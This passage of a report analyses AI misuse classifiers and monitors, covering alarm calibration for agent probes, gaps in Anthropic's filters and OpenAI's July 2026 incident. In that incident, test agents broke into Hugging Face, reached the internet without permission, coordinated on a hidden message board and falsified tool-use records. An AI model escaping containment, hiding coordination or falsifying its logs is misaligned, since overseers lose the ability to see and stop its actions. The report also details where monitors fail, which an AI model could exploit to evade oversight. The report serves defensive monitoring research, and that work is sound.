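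Later in 2026, Anthropic described the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a newer model, without saying whether they include probes. The classifiers deliberately block some requests that Anthropic believes are harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger than on earlier models. It lists in detail which activities the classifiers should block, such as writing ransomware, and which they should allow, such as fixing known flaws. But it doesn't publish how often they block harmless requests, so a security team can't tell from the list how much of its work the margin will interrupt.

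Companies can reduce these false alarms by learning more about the user. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, offers qualifying security professionals three levels of access, with classifiers that block less. Verification helps distinguish the owner from the thief because it supplies information that isn't in the prompt. It also makes the monitor depend on how well the company checks applicants.

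The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises a risk report that Anthropic published in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of suspicious exchanges, so no reviewer received a warning.

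Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's staff, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The article doesn't specify whether the missing classifiers included probes, but the failure would have been the same with any monitor. A detection rate measured offline applies only to traffic that reaches the monitor. If a monitor catches 95% of the attacks that reach it but one request in ten bypasses it, it catches at most 85.5% of attacks spread evenly over the traffic, and none from an attacker who knows how to use the unmonitored route.

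## Turning monitor scores into alarms on AI agents

The misuse probes on Gemini and Claude mostly score single requests or conversations. An AI agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and a monitor may score each one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited monitors that use a model's activations to see whether an operator could base alarms on their scores.

A high AUROC doesn't show that a monitor will work well as an alarm, since two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the one threshold an operator chooses. Researchers also tend to compute AUROC over the rows of a dataset, where a row may be one step or one attempt. But an alarm at any step can stop the task or send it to a reviewer, so the operator needs one threshold and a limit on the share of harmless tasks that raise any alarm.

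### How false alarms add up over a task

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps, independently at each step. One step passes without an alarm with probability 0.95, and all $n$ steps of a task do so with probability $0.95^n$. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

$$1-0.95^n$$

| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

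To keep the false alarm rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the operator would need a false alarm rate per step of $1-0.95^{1/10}$, or about 0.5%. That takes a stricter threshold, which usually misses more of the bad cases.

The steps of a real task aren't independent, so a false alarm rate of 5% per step can mean a rate anywhere from 5% to 50% per ten-step task. The rate is 5% if some feature of the task, such as an oddly named file, sets off the monitor at every step or at none, and 50% if no task raises more than one alarm. Gao therefore measures false alarms on whole tasks. The method records the highest score that each harmless task reaches and sets the threshold from those scores.

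### How many harmless tasks calibration takes

The operator can set the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless tasks and flag only tasks that score higher. Let $t$ be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless tasks exceed. The threshold is too low only if all $m$ tasks happened to score below $t$. Each does so with probability 0.95, so for independent tasks the chance of this is $0.95^m$. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, the operator needs

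$$0.95^m\le 0.05,\qquad m\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

which means 59 tasks. A limit of 10% takes 29 tasks. An operator with more tasks than the minimum can afford a lower threshold. With 100 tasks, the second-highest score is enough for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit.

As with conformal prediction, future tasks have to come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. The tasks must also be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one. Even if both conditions hold, the 59 tasks bound only the false-positive rate, so the monitor might still miss every bad case.

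### Tests on agents

Gao's main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools and an attacker hides instructions in the tools' output. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, attempted each case ten times. After the agent received the hidden instructions and before its next action, a monitor read its activations to predict whether it would obey them. Gao set the thresholds using 100 harmless cases, then ran the test cases once and changed nothing afterwards. Of the 82 test cases, 31 counted as both harmless and bad because the agent obeyed the instructions in some attempts but not in others.

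A monitor that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922. At the 5% setting, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once, and at the 10% setting it caught four.

Part of this contrast arises because the AUROC covers single attempts while the detection rate covers cases. The thresholds were also stricter than the test cases required. At both settings, the monitor raised no false alarms on the 75 cases with a harmless attempt, so a somewhat lower threshold might have caught more.

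This was a secondary monitor. Gao had named two others in advance as the main ones. One read only the activations at the last token, and the other combined those activations with features of the visible text. Both had an AUROC of about 0.80 and detected more than half of the bad cases at the 10% setting, but their false-positive rates were 18.7% and 20.0%, about twice the limit.

Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of at least 14 false alarms in 75 cases would be 0.17%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The two sets involved different user tasks, which may have been enough to invalidate the threshold.

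At the 10% setting, a monitor that used only the visible text, with forecasts from a larger Qwen model, caught the same 22 bad cases as the combined monitor and had the same false-positive rate. Gao notes that a model computes its activations from what it reads, so they can't contain information missing from the full text. A probe can make that information easier to extract or extract it with less compute, but on AgentDojo it added nothing to the text monitor.

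In a second test, ST-WebAgentBench, an agent uses a web browser to work in customer-management software. The combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. With so few cases, even a threshold at the highest score can't be shown to keep the false-positive rate below about 12%, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms, and Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

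These are small tests by a single author, and both used activations from one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. The 38 bad AgentDojo cases also fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Using ten attempts per case matters a lot, because each one is another chance for a harmless attempt to score high, which raises the threshold. When Gao recalibrated using only the first attempt, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 bad cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 with all ten. Gao calls the design a stress test for systems that retry, so the result of zero out of 38 doesn't show what would happen with an agent that tries each task once.

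### Two settings where monitors did better

Gao also reanalysed two earlier datasets. In one, the monitor has to recognise inputs about high-stakes situations. In the other, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before the model writes anything. The table gives the results for the monitors that combined activations with text.

| Setting | AUROC | Detected, 5% setting | False alarms | Detected, 10% setting | False alarms |
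|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

Adding activations to the text features clearly helped here. At the 5% setting, it raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% on high-stakes inputs and from 61.3% to 71.9% on refusals. Some of the refusal test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the gain remained when Gao left those requests out. False alarms stayed within both limits. Both tasks involve a single request instead of a series of actions, which probably makes them easier to calibrate.

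Gao had required a detection rate of 80% at both settings, so neither monitor passed. That requirement was Gao's own choice, and an operator who wants a reviewer to read a few suspicious requests could reasonably use a monitor with a 72% detection rate and a 2.4% false alarm rate.

The refusal data also include a case where the worse monitor had the higher AUROC. Gao retrained a monitor to perform well at low false-positive rates, and its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% setting, it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a version for the 5% setting made detection much worse, so the example shows only that AUROC and performance at a given setting can disagree.

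### Who noticed the attack of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

In its August report on the incident, OpenAI describes security tools that watched its research systems for suspicious activity. It also had models that read agents' written reasoning (their chain of thought), but had mainly used them on its own coding agents, not on research tests. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests because the tests measure what a model can do without them.

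| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity | Staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal service | Staff find that the service is compromised and take it offline; tests resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI contacts it the next day as a customer |
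| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity on internal accounts | Staff begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Hugging Face confirms a match with its own investigation |

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, its security team saw many simultaneous attempts, and their pattern soon showed that the attacker was not an ordinary human. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, three days before its announcement.

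OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned its own systems and did not indicate a link with Hugging Face. Staff discovered the link when they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials they had found and learned that it had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes this detail from OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the attack, and the 5 July alert came six days before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Around 26 May, one internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response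 didn't know about the agents' message board or how important it was. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it tested models it knew to be dangerous without enough oversight (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*).

Evidence about the detection failures, including the missed alerts, comes mostly from OpenAI itself. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers what the agents did but does not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its investigation.

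The METR report shows how much a monitor would have had to read. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified records of tool use, and that their classifier had missed some of these. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. In either case, monitoring an agent only through its own record of its actions is risky.

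### What OpenAI added

In August, OpenAI announced that it was extending chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models, and that it aimed to cover all work in which a model has tools. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, staff had found the source of the alert but let the test continue.

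OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the expanded system, which works much like the cascade that Google tested. Activation probes run first, and then a model reviews the agent's reasoning and tool use. An investigative agent can then read the entire transcript, and a further automated investigation follows before humans respond. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that the later layers also compare transcripts with network logs. This should make falsified records easier to spot. The article also reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's safety systems for three weeks and found several weaknesses.

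When OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through its new monitors, it found that they would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The escape is probably one on 9 July, although OpenAI's timeline has agents reaching the internet on 8 July. A replay is easier than live monitoring because the developers know what they need to catch. To judge the result, an outsider would need to know how many false alarms the same settings raise on ordinary runs.

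An incident in September was a better test because nobody had prepared for it. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, when it resumed with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

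*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central off-switch that the company introduced in November. Every research job has an ID number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitor requests a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. This delay occurs because the software stores permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. According to The Insider, this last rule already applied to frontier research and would soon cover the rest.

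### Can an alarm come in time?

Critics object that detection may come too late to prevent harm. CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) repeats the technology site The Register's questions about how much damage a rogue agent could do in 35 seconds and how quickly the monitors would signal a problem in the first place.

The July attack supports the objection, since OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended. On 19 July, agents also gained further access to OpenAI's own systems between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. But most of the delay was avoidable. OpenAI wasn't reading the agents' reasoning during these tests, and staff who received an alert two weeks before the attack decided not to stop the tests. In September, about 18 minutes passed between the breach and human review. The 35 seconds is short by comparison,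 so OpenAI has more to gain from faster alerts and decisions than from a faster switch.

A large group of agents also gives a monitor many chances to catch one. About 700 agents took part in the attack. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of catching each one, its chance of missing all of them would have been less than 1 in 1,000. But agents that share methods may all escape in the same way, so the true chance of missing them all could be much higher.

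Stopping an agent automatically when an alarm fires removes the wait for a person, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. At a false-positive rate of 5% per step, automatic stops would interrupt 40.1% of harmless ten-step tasks if the steps were independent. Even a rate of 5% per run would be a burden at OpenAI's scale. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and every 10,000 harmless runs would produce 500 false alarms. If staff spent the full 30 minutes on each, they would need 250 hours.

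Stopping an agent doesn't always help, either. Gao cites research by Rakshith Vasudev and colleagues in which a monitor predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, yet intervening on its predictions could make the agents less successful. An operator could reduce the harm from false alarms by pausing a run instead of ending it, then resuming it if the alarm proves false. A pause does little harm in a training run but could cause damage if the agent is halfway through changing a live database.

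A monitor has to check an action before it runs if the action could do irreversible harm within seconds. OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode in which a second model reviews any tool call that needs special permission and can block it or ask the user. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the July incident. However, the agent has to wait for each review, and a reviewer that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless calls would interrupt a long task as often as any other monitor with that false alarm rate.
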